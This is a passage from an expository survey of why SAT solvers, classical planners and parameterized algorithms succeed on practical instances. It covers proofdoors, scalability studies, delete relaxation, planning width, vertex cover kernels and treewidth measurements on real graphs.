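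Mull and colleagues point out that communities could still reduce the time from, say, 2^(n^(1/2)) to 2^(n^(1/4)), which might be enough in practice. The theorem also does not cover very small communities. If communities have only about log n variables, one of them will almost certainly be unsatisfiable on its own, which gives a short proof. In their experiments with the solver MiniSat, the size of the communities mattered far more than the size of the formula. Formulas with 165,000 variables took only about three times as long as formulas with 3,000 variables when the communities in both had about 270 variables.

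### Proofdoors

The properties above mostly describe a formula's graph, but *Proofdoors and Efficiency of CDCL Solvers* (Singh, Vinyals and Ganesh, 2026) starts from how solvers seem to work. A solver often processes one part of a formula, derives what follows from it, and moves on without needing to return.

To make this precise, divide an unsatisfiable formula into chunks A₁, …, A_k in some order. After each chunk A_j except the last, write a summary I_j, which is a set of clauses that

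- follows from A_j and the previous summary,
- contains only variables that also occur in later chunks, and
- contradicts the later chunks taken together.

Logicians call such a summary an *interpolant*. The chunks and their summaries form a *proofdoor*. For example, if each chunk describes one time step of a circuit, the summary could describe the states the circuit may have reached so far. The summary contradicts the remaining chunks if none of those states leads to an error.

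Four numbers describe a proofdoor. There are k chunks, and no summary has more than c clauses. Each clause of a summary depends on at most s clauses of the previous one. Finally, each chunk has *pathwidth* at most w, where pathwidth measures how close a graph is to a path. Singh and colleagues proved that a formula with n variables and such a proofdoor has a resolution proof of size

O(n · 3^(w+s) · k · c).

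Deriving one clause of a summary requires only the current chunk and at most s earlier clauses. Together these have pathwidth at most w + s, and an older theorem gives a proof of size about n · 3^(w+s) for formulas of that pathwidth. The proof repeats this step for up to c clauses in each of the k chunks. Its total size is polynomial in n if w and s grow no faster than log n, and c and k no faster than n. Singh and colleagues call a proofdoor within these limits *small*.

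One example is a check that a simplified floating-point adder gives the same result for a + b and b + a. The formula describes two copies of the adder, one with its inputs swapped, and requires their outputs to differ somewhere. The formula has large pathwidth but a small proofdoor. The proofdoor's chunks follow the stages of the adder, and its summaries record which wires in the two copies must carry equal values.

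The choice of chunks can greatly affect the length of the proof. Suppose a formula compares two ways of multiplying n-bit numbers. If the chunks separate one multiplier from everything else, some summary must have at least 2ⁿ clauses, but working through both multipliers side by side gives a short proof of the same fact.

Singh and colleagues also proved that CDCL can refute every formula with a small proofdoor in polynomial time, but their proof assumes an idealised solver that always picks the right variable and value, restarts after every conflict, and never deletes a learned clause. A short run therefore exists, but a real solver may not find it.

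### A test on 766 hardware circuits

Mull and colleagues suggested testing solvers on families of industrial formulas of growing size, to see whether CDCL avoids exponential growth in solving time or only postpones it. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) did this in *Understanding CDCL Solvers via Scalability Studies and Proofdoors*, using 766 circuits from a hardware verification competition. For each circuit, they wrote formulas for K = 1 to 100 steps. The formula for K is satisfiable if the circuit can first break a given rule at step K. They ran the solver CaDiCaL on these formulas until one was satisfiable or took too long, then fitted curves to the solving times.

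Solving time grew linearly with formula size in 333 families, polynomially but faster than linearly in 268, and exponentially in 148. The other 17 had too few data points. These labels describe the best-fitting curve over the sizes tested, so a family could behave differently at greater depths. Still, the result answers part of the original puzzle, because CDCL showed exponential growth on about a fifth of these industrial families.

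With a DPLL solver, only 169 families scaled linearly and 236 scaled exponentially. Clause learning therefore explains why many of the families are easy, but a good number are easy without it.

None of the older explanations distinguishes the families CDCL solves in linear time from those that take exponential time. Both kinds have similar clause-to-variable ratios and high modularity. The formulas also have low treewidth, but an algorithm that exploited this would take time linear in K on every family, so treewidth can't explain why CDCL is slow on some of them.

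Proofdoors do better at separating the linear families from the exponential ones. In many of the linear families that Zhang and colleagues could test, the summaries stayed below a constant size as K grew, while in most of the exponential families they grew exponentially. The family 6s54 is exponential for odd K and linear for even K, and its proofdoor size follows the same pattern.

They also tested whether the solver builds the summaries as it runs. It need not learn the same clauses, so they checked whether its learned clauses allowed the same propagations in the right order. With summaries from a standard interpolation program, this held for 102 of the 133 linear families for which the test finished, and for 7 of 18 exponential ones. With the logically strongest summaries, it held for 41 of 48 linear families and 3 of 4 exponential ones. The tests ran out of time on most exponential families,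 so there is little evidence about what the solver does on them. The difference in summary size is better supported, although it too comes only from families where the computation was feasible.

Zhang and colleagues then scrambled formulas from the linear families. They shuffled the clauses and the literals within them, and occasionally swapped a variable with its negation. Scrambling doesn't affect whether a formula is satisfiable or how long its shortest proof is, but CaDiCaL took 738 per cent longer on average. They could compute proofdoors at three or more depths for 184 of the scrambled families, and the size of these proofdoors still grew linearly in only 27.7 per cent of them. They attribute this to the solver picking its variables in a worse order after scrambling. But the proofdoors came from the interpolation program rather than from CaDiCaL, so the experiment shows only that both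 programs are sensitive to the order in which the formula is written. Industrial formulas are apparently easy partly because engineers' tools write related clauses close together.

Proofdoors are the best explanation so far for this one application, but they leave much of the solvers' success unexplained. They apply only to unsatisfiable formulas, while more than half of the formulas that the 2025 competition winner solved were satisfiable. Zhang and colleagues did not study the proofdoors of the 268 polynomial families. They also turned off the solver's simplification methods and its deletion of learned clauses, although turning deletion back on did not change the labels of 730 families. Ganesh co-wrote both papers on proofdoors, and a test by another group, on formulas from planning or software, would be more convincing.

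### Where clause learning must fail

Some formulas have no short resolution proof. The best-known example is based on the pigeonhole principle, by which t + 1 pigeons can't each have their own hole if there are only t holes. The formula has a variable for each pair of a pigeon and a hole. Its clauses place every pigeon in some hole and forbid two pigeons from sharing one. Haken proved in 1985 that every resolution proof that these clauses can't all be satisfied has length exponential in t.

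This result is stronger than NP-hardness in one respect, because the same formulas are hard for every solver that uses only resolution. The proof also does not assume P ≠ NP. But the result applies only to resolution, and a person can see the answer immediately by counting. Solver developers have found ways around this limit. The 2023 winner added new variables to the formula, a technique that Biere and colleagues describe as a form of *extended resolution*, which is a more powerful proof system. They note that the 2023 set included pigeonhole formulas. The 2026 winner combined the solver Kissat with Satsuma, a tool that exploits symmetries.

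Chvátal and Szemerédi proved in 1988 that random unsatisfiable formulas are also hard for resolution. These formulas have no obvious symmetry that a solver could exploit.

Even when a short proof exists, finding it can be hard. With perfect guesses and restarts, CDCL can match any resolution proof up to a polynomial factor, so a solver's success depends on how well it guesses. Atserias and Müller proved in 2020 that finding short resolution proofs is NP-hard. So if P ≠ NP, no rule for choosing variables can always lead a solver to a proof in time polynomial in the length of the shortest one. This is again a worst-case result, and CaDiCaL still finds short proofs for the linear hardware families with ordinary heuristics.

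No algorithm can list all such exceptions. Singh and colleagues proved that it is undecidable whether a program that generates unsatisfiable formulas produces a family with polynomial-size resolution proofs. Their proof uses a program that prints a trivial contradiction at each step until a chosen computation halts, then prints ever larger pigeonhole formulas. The family has short proofs exactly when the computation never halts, and no algorithm can decide in general whether a computation halts. A property such as a small proofdoor can still guarantee short proofs for some families.

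## Why planners succeed on benchmark domains

A planner looks for a sequence of actions, and in the worst case even the shortest sequence that solves the task is exponentially long, whereas the size of a SAT assignment is known in advance. General-purpose planners nevertheless solve large tasks in logistics, satellite scheduling and many other areas. Researchers understand this success somewhat better than that of SAT solvers because planning tasks come in *domains*, families of tasks that share the same kinds of action, and a theorist can prove something about a whole domain at once.

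### Facts, actions and goals

In *classical planning*, the agent knows the initial state, and every action has a predictable result. A *state* is the set of facts that are true at a given moment. An *action* has preconditions that must be true before the agent can use it, an *add list* of facts it makes true, and a *delete list* of facts it makes false. A *plan* is a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to one in which all the goal facts are true.

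In a small delivery task, a van and parcel 1 start at depot A, parcel 2 starts at depot B, and the goal is to swap the parcels. Driving from A to B adds "van at B" and deletes "van at A". Loading a parcel adds "parcel in van" and deletes the parcel's old position, and unloading does the reverse. The shortest plan has six actions: load parcel 1, drive to B, unload it, load parcel 2, drive back and unload it.

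This task has only 18 states, but one with 10 depots and 20 parcels has about 7 × 10²¹. Bylander proved in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* (1994) that deciding whether any plan exists is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems in PSPACE. He had already shown in *Complexity Results for Planning* (1991) that the problem stays PSPACE-complete even when each action has at most two preconditions, both positive, and at most two effects.

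### Ignoring what actions undo

Many planners estimate how far a state is from the goal by solving an easier version of the task, the *delete relaxation*, in which actions have no delete lists, so facts never become false. After a van drives from A to B, it is at both depots, so the relaxed delivery task needs no return trip and takes five actions instead of six. Along the real plan, the estimate is 5, 4, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0. It never rises, so a planner that follows it reaches the goal.

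Finding some relaxed plan is easy, because a program can keep applying every available action until no new facts appear. Finding a shortest one is NP-hard, although Betz and Helmert (2009) identified benchmark domains in which it is easy. The planner Fast Forward (FF, 2000) uses a relaxed plan that is usually short. For example, if ten parcels and ten vans are at one depot, FF may count a separate van for each parcel and estimate 30 actions when 21 are enough.

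FF searches outwards from its current state, first one action ahead, then two, and so on, until it finds a state with a lower estimated distance to the goal. It moves there and starts again. The effort grows exponentially only with the distance to the next improvement, so the search is fast if improvements are always close.

The estimate can be misleading, though. Suppose a van at A carries one parcel for B and one for C. One-way streets lead from A to B and from A to C, and the only road between B and C is ten stretches long. The relaxed plan has four actions, because it lets the van drive to both towns from A. The real plan has 13, and when the van reaches B, the estimate rises from 4 to 12. The starting point is a *local minimum*, where every available action raises the estimate, and FF has to search ten actions ahead before the estimate drops below 4.

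Fuel causes a worse problem. Relaxed actions never use up fuel, so the estimate can look promising when the van no longer has enough to finish, and such a state is called an *unrecognised dead end*.

### Thirty domains under the exact estimate

Hoffmann (2005), in *Where "Ignoring Delete Lists" Works*, examined how often these problems arise in 30 common benchmark domains, including all those from the first four international planning competitions. He assumed that the planner knows the exact length of the shortest relaxed plan.

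- In 24 domains, there are no unrecognised dead ends.
- In 17 of those 24, the number of steps needed to escape from a local minimum has a fixed limit, however large the task. Thirteen of them have no local minima at all.
- In 12 of those 17, there is also a fixed limit on the steps needed to cross a flat stretch, where the estimate stays the same.

In the last 12 domains, FF's search would take only polynomial time.

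Hoffmann also proved a theorem that explains many of these results. A domain without unrecognised dead ends has no local minima if every action passes two tests. First, whenever the action begins a shortest real plan, some shortest relaxed plan also contains it. Second, either the agent can undo the action, or the facts it deletes are of no further use. The van that swaps parcels passes both tests. It drives to B only to move a parcel, and even a relaxed plan can't deliver that parcel without the trip. The one-way streets fail the second test.

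The theorems assume an exact estimate that no real planner computes, so Hoffmann also sampled states from random tasks and measured FF's own estimate. Eleven of the 13 domains without local minima behaved almost as the theory predicts. In 220 of 230 groups of tasks, no sampled state required the estimate to rise on the way to the goal. FF also did very well in practice on 11 of the 12 easiest domains.

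Counting the goals not yet achieved gives a much cruder estimate, but even this has fixed limits of this kind in all 12 of those domains. In Logistics, where trucks and aeroplanes carry packages between cities, the agent can always deliver one more package within 12 actions. This limit is too large for practical search, whereas with the exact relaxed estimate FF never has to look more than two actions ahead. But it suggests that the domains are easy because the agent can achieve the goals one by one, each in a few steps.

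### Some plan or the shortest plan

*New Complexity Results for Classical Planning Benchmarks* (Helmert, 2006) classified the domains of the 2002 and 2004 planning competitions by worst-case complexity. In five of them (Depots, Driverlog, Rovers, Satellite and Zenotravel), a simple algorithm finds a plan in polynomial time by handling one goal at a time, but finding a shortest plan is NP-hard.

Finding a shortest plan for the delivery task is hard because the parcels can require conflicting visit orders. Parcel 1 must go from A to B and parcel 2 from B to A, so the van must visit one of those depots twice. With many depots and parcels there are many such cycles of requirements, and a shortest plan has to satisfy them all with as few repeat visits as possible. Minimizing repeat visits is NP-hard even if every depot has a direct road to every other. Delivering the parcels one at a time avoids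 this problem and takes at most four actions per parcel. Any plan must load and unload each parcel, so the result is at most twice as long as the shortest plan.

Some other domains are harder. Even finding a plan of any length is NP-hard in Pipesworld, which models oil products in a pipeline network, and PSPACE-complete in Airport, which models ground traffic. PSR, which models restoring power after a fault, is easier, since even a shortest plan can be found in polynomial time.

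These classifications are poor predictors of how well general planners perform. PSR, Depots and Driverlog were among the most difficult domains for FF, although specialised algorithms solve them quickly. A general planner has to find the structure that a specialised algorithm has built in. But FF did well on Airport, because the competition tasks were much easier than the domain's worst cases.

### Planning width

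In *Width and Serialization of Classical Planning Problems*, Lipovetzky and Geffner (2012) measured how many facts a planner has to keep track of at once. Their search method IW(k) explores states in order of their distance from the start and discards any state that contains no new combination of at most k facts. IW(1), for example, keeps a state only if it contains a fact that no earlier state contained.

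Suppose the only goal in the delivery task is to bring parcel 1 to B. IW(1) reaches "parcel 1 in van" by loading and "van at B" by driving there empty. When it then reaches the state with the loaded van at B, neither fact is new, so it discards that state, which the plan needs. IW(2) keeps the state because the pair of facts is new, and finds the three-action plan.

The formal definition uses chains of fact sets. The first set holds at the start. The agent must be able to turn every shortest plan for one set into a shortest plan for the next by adding one action, and every shortest plan for the last set must be a shortest plan for the goal. The *width* of a task is the smallest w such that some such chain has at most w facts in each set. Here one such chain is {van at A}, {parcel 1 in van}, {parcel 1 in van, van at B}, {parcel 1 at B}, and the width is 2.

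If a task has n possible facts, width w and at most b available actions in any state, IW(w) finds a shortest plan in time

O(b · n^(2w−1)).

For a problem with n facts and width w, the search keeps on the order of n^w states, each with up to b successors, and checks about n^(w−1) combinations for each new fact in a successor. The bound on the total number of checks therefore grows with n as n^(2w−1). With 1,000 facts, going from width 1 to width 2 multiplies this bound by a million.

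Computing the width is as hard as finding a shortest plan, so Lipovetzky and Geffner recorded the smallest k for which IW(k) found any plan. This k is never larger than the width. They split every task in all 37 competition domains up to 2012 into tasks with one goal fact each, which gave 37,921 tasks. IW(1) or IW(2) solved more than 88 per cent of these, including every one in 26 of the domains. Each original task counts once per goal fact, so this percentage is not a share of whole competition tasks.

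Most real tasks have several goals. *Width-based Algorithms for Classical Planning* (Lipovetzky and Geffner, 2014) describes a planner that uses IW to achieve them one at a time. Without estimating the distance to the goal, it solved more tasks than a standard search guided by an estimate based on the delete relaxation. The order and choice of subgoals matter. In *General Policies, Subgoal Structure, and Planning Width*, Bonet and Geffner (2023) call a way of splitting a task good if all the subproblems have small width. In many domains where taking the goals one by one fails, a few better subgoals written by a person make the tasks provably easy.

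### Dead ends, tangled goals and puzzles

Zenotravel and Mystery show how dead ends affect planning. Both are transport domains with limited fuel, but aeroplanes in Zenotravel can refuel and trucks in Mystery can't. A planner in Zenotravel never has to look more than a few steps ahead to find an improvement, whereas in Mystery it can go arbitrarily far down a hopeless path before the dead end shows up in the relaxed estimate. Five other domains in Hoffmann's study have the same problem, including Airport and the card game Freecell. In Mystery, the problem largely disappears if a task provides far more fuel than the deliveries need.

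Goals also cause trouble if achieving one means undoing another. Suppose a robot arm must move a tower of blocks onto a new bottom block, keeping the same order. Nearly all the goal facts, such as "block 1 is on block 2", already hold, but the arm has to undo them first. The relaxed estimate rises as the arm takes the tower apart, so taller towers create deeper local minima.

Puzzle designers create such conflicts on purpose. In the Towers of Hanoi, the relaxed estimate is the number of discs not yet in their final place. There are no local minima, but with ten discs the estimate stays at 10 for the first 511 moves of the shortest plan. Helmert's proof that Airport is PSPACE-complete likewise turns a sliding-token puzzle into an airport where planes block each other, and for some of these tasks even the shortest plan is exponentially long.

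### Planners from 1998 to 2023

In *Planner Museum* (2026), Lequen, Joergensen and colleagues ran 29 planners from past competitions on the same modern machines, with 30 minutes and 4 GiB of memory per task. They took tasks from 42 domains and scaled up the older ones to keep them challenging. The table lists each planner that set a new record.

| Competition year | Planner | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
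| 1998 | BlackBox2 | 42 |
| 2000 | FF | 537 |
| 2008 | LAMA | 644 |
| 2011 | LAMA (new version) | 781 |
| 2014 | Mercury | 819 |
| 2018 | Saarplan | 926 |
| 2023 | Levitron | 953 |

FF brought by far the largest increase in tasks solved. The previous record holder, BlackBox2, translates planning tasks into SAT formulas. FF uses the delete relaxation, which ignores actions' delete lists, but this alone does not explain the increase, because HSP, a 1998 planner that also ignored delete lists, solved only 37 tasks. FF combined the relaxation with a better estimate of the distance to the goal and a different search method.

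Progress since 2018 looks slow, but the test set contains none of the domains introduced in 2023, which may put the newest planners at a disadvantage. In the 2023 competition, LAMA came fourth of 22 in the track that rewards short plans and beat every competitor in the track that rewards speed. *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) also used LAMA as the reference planner in its tests of three language models.

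No planner is best on every domain. On Scanalyzer, System R, a planner from 2000, solved all 30 tasks, while almost no other planner solved more than 20. Lequen and colleagues counted a task as solved regardless of the plan's length, so their figures measure success at finding any plan, which Helmert showed is easier in many domains than finding a shortest one.

### Competition tasks and an agent's tasks

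Competition domains are a small and lopsided sample of possible planning tasks. Helmert (2006), in *Solving Planning Tasks in Theory and Practice*, found that about half of them are closely related to transport planning, and that polynomial-time algorithms solve most of these. Researchers also develop their planners on the competition domains. Of eight papers on general deterministic planning at a leading conference in 2005, seven used only those domains for testing. So good results may partly reflect how well the planners fit the benchmarks.

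The Airport domain is some evidence on the other side. The organisers of the 2004 competition wanted realistic domains, and some of the Airport tasks are faithful translations of data from Munich Airport. The domain is PSPACE-complete, but planes at a working airport rarely block each other as badly as the pieces of a puzzle do, and FF performed well. But this is a single case, and airport managers have good reason to keep planes from blocking each other.

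Classical planning also leaves out much of what makes acting difficult. Agents often don't know the exact state of the world or what their actions will do, and deciding whether a plan exists is even harder when they can observe only part of the state. Adding numerical quantities makes the general problem undecidable in most versions. The International Planning Competition scheduled separate tracks for numerical planning in 2026.

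Finally, someone has already chosen the facts and actions that describe a competition task, and this choice can greatly affect how hard the task is for a planner. Hoffmann compared two versions of a block-stacking task. If a robot arm picks up and puts down each block in separate actions, local minima can be arbitrarily hard to escape. If a single action moves a block from one place to another, there are no local minima, and FF is much faster. An agent without an engineer to describe its situation has to find a good description itself.

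## Fixed-parameter algorithms and small structural parameters

The width-based planners of the previous section are fast only if the width is small, because the width appears in the exponent of their running time. *Parameterized complexity*, a theory that Downey and Fellows developed in the 1990s, asks when an algorithm can do better than this. It attaches a number k, the *parameter*, to every instance, such as the size of the solution or some measure of the instance's structure. A problem is *fixed-parameter tractable* (FPT) if some algorithm solves every instance of size n in time

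f(k) · n^c,

where c is a constant and f can be any computable function, however fast it grows. An algorithm that takes n^k steps also runs in polynomial time for each fixed k, but it is far slower. For n = 1,000 and k = 10, 2^k · n is about a million and n^k is 10³⁰. Doubling n doubles the first number and multiplies the second by about a thousand.

### Vertex cover

Suppose a city can afford k cameras and wants to place them at junctions so that every street has a camera on at least one end. This is the *Vertex Cover* problem of choosing at most k points of a graph so that every line has a chosen endpoint. With 1,000 junctions and 20 cameras, there are about 3 × 10⁴¹ ways to place them.

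A better method picks any street without a camera. One of the street's two ends must get a camera, so the algorithm tries each end in turn, then repeats with another uncovered street. It abandons a branch if streets remain uncovered after k cameras. Each choice has two options and uses one camera, so there are at most 2^k branches, or about a million for k = 20. The size of the city affects only the work within each branch, which grows linearly.

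Theorists have since reduced the base of the exponential. Branching on junctions with many streets helps, because if such a junction has no camera, each of its neighbours must have one. *A faster algorithm for Vertex Cover parameterized by solution size* (Harris and Narayanaswamy, 2022) reduced the number of branches to 1.25284^k. For k = 100 this is about 6 billion, compared with 32 billion for the previous record and 10³⁰ for the simple method.

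The parameter still has to be small, which is often impossible. If a graph contains m lines that share no endpoints, every cover needs at least m points. If 500 streets connect 1,000 junctions in separate pairs, k is at least 500, and even the best bound is about 10⁴⁹. For this reason, *Faster Parameterized Algorithms using Linear Programming* (2012) uses a different parameter, the number of points by which the cover exceeds m.

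Shrinking the instance before searching it also helps. A junction with more than k streets must have a camera, because otherwise each of its neighbours would need one, and there are more than k of them. *Buss's rule* is to place that camera, remove the streets it covers, lower k by one and look for another such junction. Once no such junction is left, k cameras can cover at most k² streets, so if more than k² streets remain, there is no solution. With k = 20, at most 400 streets are left to search, however large the city is. This is an example of *kernelization*, which reduces an instance in polynomial time to an equivalent one, the *kernel*, whose size depends only on k. Every FPT problem has a kernel, although it may be exponentially large in k.

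### Graphs that are almost trees

Other parameters describe the shape of the instance. The best known is *treewidth*, which measures how close a graph is to a tree, a connected graph without cycles. A *tree decomposition* sorts the points of a graph into overlapping groups, called *bags*, and links the bags into a tree. It must meet three conditions:

- every point is in some bag,
- the two ends of every line appear together in some bag, and
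- the bags that contain any given point form a connected part of the tree.

The width of a decomposition is the size of its largest bag minus one, and the treewidth of a graph is the smallest width among its decompositions. Trees have treewidth 1, cycles have 2, and a graph of k + 1 points all joined to each other has k.

Take a square with corners 1, 2, 3 and 4 in order, and a fifth point joined only to 4. The bags {1, 2, 3}, {1, 3, 4} and {4, 5}, linked in that order, form a decomposition of width 2. An algorithm can find a smallest vertex cover by working through them:

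1. Point 2 appears only in the first bag, so the algorithm can deal with it there. If the cover contains both 1 and 3, it doesn't need 2. Otherwise it does.
2. Points 1 and 3 do not appear after the second bag. If the cover contains 4, the cheapest choice is to leave out 1 and 3 and include 2, which costs one point besides 4. If it leaves out 4, it must contain 1 and 3, which costs two.
3. In the last bag, a cover with 4 needs nothing more and has two points in all. A cover without 4 also needs 5 and has three. The smallest cover is therefore {2, 4}.

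This method, called *dynamic programming*, stores only the best cost for each combination of choices within a bag, not how the rest of the graph achieved that cost. A graph with n points and treewidth w needs at most n bags, each with up to 2^(w+1) combinations. For a graph with a million points, that means about two billion table entries if the treewidth is 10, and about 2 × 10¹⁸ if it is 40. *A c^k n 5-Approximation Algorithm for Treewidth* (2013) notes that, given a decomposition of width k, dynamic programming solves many problems in time 2^(O(k)) · n. Dynamic programming also makes exact Bayesian inference feasible when the network of variables has small treewidth.

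Courcelle's theorem, from 1990, gives such an algorithm for every property that can be written in *monadic second-order logic*, whose formulas refer to points, lines and sets of these. For example, a map-colouring problem can be solved with three colours if there are three sets that together contain every point, and no line joins two points in the same set. Given a formula φ and a graph with n points and treewidth w, Courcelle's algorithm decides in time f(φ, w) · n whether the graph has the property. It translates φ into a machine with a fixed number of states, which reads the tree decomposition from the leaves to the root.

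But the machine can be enormous, because each switch between "there is" and "for all" in the formula can make it exponentially larger. As a result, f outgrows every tower of exponentials of fixed height. A tower of five 2s is a number with 19,729 digits. Maniu, Senellart and Jog (2019), in *An Experimental Study of the Treewidth of Real-World Graph Data*, write that results of this kind have so far been mostly of theoretical interest, mainly because of f.

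### When a small parameter does not help

The points outside a vertex cover have no lines between them, so they form an independent set, as in the puzzle from the first section. A graph with n points therefore has a cover of size k exactly when it has an independent set of size n − k. Both problems are NP-hard, but they differ when the parameter is the solution size k. Vertex Cover is FPT, whereas every known algorithm for finding an independent set of size k has k in the exponent of n. Fast vertex cover algorithms don't solve 3-SAT quickly because the cover grows with the formula. For m clauses, the puzzle requires finding m unjoined points out of 3m, so the corresponding cover has 2m points.

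Theorists usually state the hard case in terms of *k-Clique*, the problem of finding k points all joined to each other. A problem is *W[1]-hard* if k-Clique reduces to it in FPT time, with a new parameter that depends only on the old one. The standard assumption, W[1] ≠ FPT, is stronger than P ≠ NP and holds exactly when no algorithm solves k-Clique in time f(k) · n^c.

Researchers can use this assumption to expose mistakes as well as to prove limits. *Pure Nash Equilibria in Graphical Games of Bounded Width Revisited* (Lu, 2026) studies games in which each player's payoff depends on at most Δ others, and asks whether some combination of fixed actions is an equilibrium. With α actions per player, the running time of the natural dynamic programming method grows as α^((Δ+1)w). A 2015 paper had claimed to reduce the exponent to a constant times w, regardless of Δ. Lu found an error in that paper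 and showed that any such algorithm would imply W[1] = FPT. Lu also gives an algorithm with a smaller improvement, which lowers the α^((Δ+1)w) factor from about a million to about 33,000 for two actions, Δ = 3 and w = 5.

Lower bounds on how fast the exponent must grow have mostly relied on the exponential time hypothesis (ETH). Suppose we divide the clauses of a 3-SAT formula into k groups, draw a point for each way of satisfying one group, and join points from different groups if they agree on all shared variables. A clique of k points then gives a satisfying assignment. If the formula has n variables and a number of clauses proportional to n, the graph has about k · 2^(O(n/k)) points. An algorithm for k-Clique on N points whose exponent grew more slowly than k would therefore solve 3-SAT in subexponential time, which ETH rules out.

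If the recent refutations of ETH hold up, this argument no longer works. The failure of ETH does not imply W[1] = FPT, however, so the distinction between Vertex Cover and k-Clique survives. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) therefore derives lower bounds from W[1] ≠ FPT. According to *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times*, the refutations would also give an algorithm for Vertex Cover that is subexponential in the number of vertices. The same paper finds no such consequence for several problems whose solutions must be connected. The natural way to write connectivity as a formula needs on the order of n log n variables, which is too many for the new algorithms to help.

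If the *Parameterized Inapproximability Hypothesis* holds, accepting approximate answers does not let an agent escape W[1]-hardness for a basic kind of constraint problem. The problem has k variables, each with n possible values, and every constraint involves two variables. The hypothesis states that, for some constant ε > 0, no FPT algorithm can distinguish satisfiable instances from those where every assignment violates at least a fraction ε of the constraints.

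*Parameterized Inapproximability Hypothesis under ETH* (Guruswami, Lin and colleagues, 2023) proved that ETH implies the hypothesis. The main task was to turn instances in which every assignment violates at least one constraint into instances in which every assignment violates many. The usual tool is an error-correcting code, which spreads a proposed solution over more symbols so that spot checks catch any false solution with a fixed probability. But the usual codes make the encoded solution about n^k symbols long, which is too long for an FPT reduction. Guruswami and colleagues instead wrote each value as a long list of entries from a small set and encoded the lists position by position, so that the number of symbols depends only on k. To make this possible, they first reduced 3-SAT to a problem with two types of constraint, linear equations and checks that apply to each position separately.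 The problem is hard only when both types are present.

The first version gave a lower bound on running time of only f(k) · n^(Ω(√log log k)). With logarithms to base 2, √log log k is 2 when k is 65,536. Guruswami, Lin and colleagues raised the exponent almost to k in *Almost Optimal Time Lower Bound for Approximating Parameterized Clique, CSP, and More* (2024). They also showed that, under ETH, finding a k/2-point clique in a graph that contains a k-point clique takes nearly as long.

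If ETH is false, both results lose their support, although the hypothesis itself may still be true. The case for k-Clique is stronger, because it needs only the assumption that W[1] ≠ FPT. Guruswami and colleagues cite earlier work showing that this assumption rules out FPT approximation algorithms for the problem. So, under that assumption, there is at least one central problem for which a small parameter and a tolerance for error together do not guarantee an efficient algorithm.

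### The treewidth of roads, friendships and web pages

Maniu and colleagues estimated the treewidth of 25 real graphs, with between a few thousand and several million points. They used greedy methods for upper bounds and other methods for lower bounds. One of the greedy methods repeatedly picks the point with the fewest neighbours, joins those neighbours to each other, and removes the point. Each removed point forms a bag with its neighbours. The table shows a selection.

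| Graph | Points | Treewidth at least | Treewidth at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western US power grid | 4,941 | 10 | 18 |
| Paris public transport | 17,720 | 28 | 86 |
| California roads | 1,965,206 | 5 | 252 |
| Paris streets | 4,325,486 | 55 | 521 |
| European royal families | 3,007 | 11 | 24 |
| Yeast proteins | 2,284 | 54 | 255 |
| Facebook friendships | 4,039 | 142 | 247 |
| Enron emails | 36,692 | 257 | 1,989 |
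| Wikipedia links | 252,335 | 1,007 | 19,876 |

Infrastructure networks are much closer to trees than social networks or the web are. The Facebook sample has fewer points than the power grid but at least seven times its treewidth. Part of the reason may be that many social and web graphs have hubs with very many connections, whereas roads rarely cross without a junction. The upper bounds on treewidth for road networks fit the formula 3.28 · n^0.32, so the bound only about doubles when the number of junctions grows tenfold. The royal family tree is not a tree in the graph sense, partly because cousins married each other.

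Whether dynamic programming is feasible depends on the width itself, and most of these graphs are too wide. A table for the Paris streets could have 2⁵⁶ entries, or about 7 × 10¹⁶, even if the true treewidth equalled the lower bound. The bounds for California are so far apart that its road network might still be manageable, but nobody has found a decomposition that shows it. Maniu and colleagues conclude that treewidth is generally too large for these algorithms to work directly.

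Partial decompositions, which stop at a small width and leave the rest of the graph as a dense core, were more successful. An algorithm can then use dynamic programming on the tree-like fringe and a slower method on the core. At widths between 5 and 10, the core of some road networks had only about 10 per cent of the original edges. The core of most other graphs had about half, and in two of the densest graphs it had almost all of them.

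Database queries are structurally much simpler than the data they run on. Maniu and colleagues cite a study of more than 15 million queries in which almost all had treewidth 1. Fewer than 0.003 per cent had treewidth 2, and one had treewidth 3.

### The PACE challenge

Since 2016, the PACE challenge has tested how well parameterized algorithms work as software. *The PACE 2025 Parameterized Algorithms and Computational Experiments Challenge*, by Grobler and Siebertz, reports on the 2025 round, which used two problems that are not FPT in solution size under standard assumptions. In *Dominating Set*, the task is to choose as few points in a network as possible so that every other point is joined to a chosen one. In *Hitting Set*, the task is to choose the fewest elements that include at least one from each of a list of sets. Solvers had 30 minutes for each of 100 undisclosed instances to find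 a solution and prove it optimal.

The best solvers solved 81 instances of Dominating Set and 79 of Hitting Set. Every instance based on roads, SAT formulas or social networks was solved by at least one solver. The unsolved instances, 14 for one problem and 15 for the other, were all *Watts–Strogatz graphs*, which are made by joining points in a ring to their nearest neighbours and then redirecting some of the lines at random. Maniu and colleagues found that such graphs have high treewidth for all but trivial settings. But high treewidth can't be the whole explanation, because solvers handled many large social networks quickly. Grobler and Siebertz note that the optimal solutions for those networks were typically very small.

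The winning solver in both exact tracks applied a few reduction rules, similar in spirit to Buss's rule, and passed what remained to a solver for MaxSAT, the problem of satisfying as many clauses as possible. It did not use treewidth. *PACE Solver Description* (Dobler, Fink and Rocton, 2025) describes the runner-up, which computed a tree decomposition but used dynamic programming only if the width was at most 13. For Dominating Set, the standard method distinguishes three states for each point (chosen, covered by a neighbour, or not yet covered), so a bag at that limit can have 3¹⁴, or almost five million, combinations. On wider graphs, the runner-up usually used MaxSAT too. The two solvers were only one instance apart on Dominating Set and tied on Hitting Set, so general-purpose search seems to exploit much of the structure that makes these instances easy, even when no one has identified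 the relevant parameter.

### Structure that exists but is hard to find

Dynamic programming on a graph of small treewidth needs a tree decomposition, and finding one of minimum width is NP-hard. Bodlaender's exact algorithm takes linear time for any fixed treewidth k, but its running time includes a factor of 2^(O(k³)). Korhonen's algorithm, from *A Single-Exponential Time 2-Approximation Algorithm for Treewidth* (2021), has a smaller factor but may return a decomposition up to about twice the optimal width. *Optimized 2-Approximation of Treewidth* (2024) gives that factor as roughly 1782^k and lowers it to 81^k, which is still about 10¹⁹ for k = 10. *Treewidth Inapproximability and Tight ETH Lower Bound* (2024) shows that polynomial-time algorithms cannot approximate treewidth arbitrarily closely unless P = NP.

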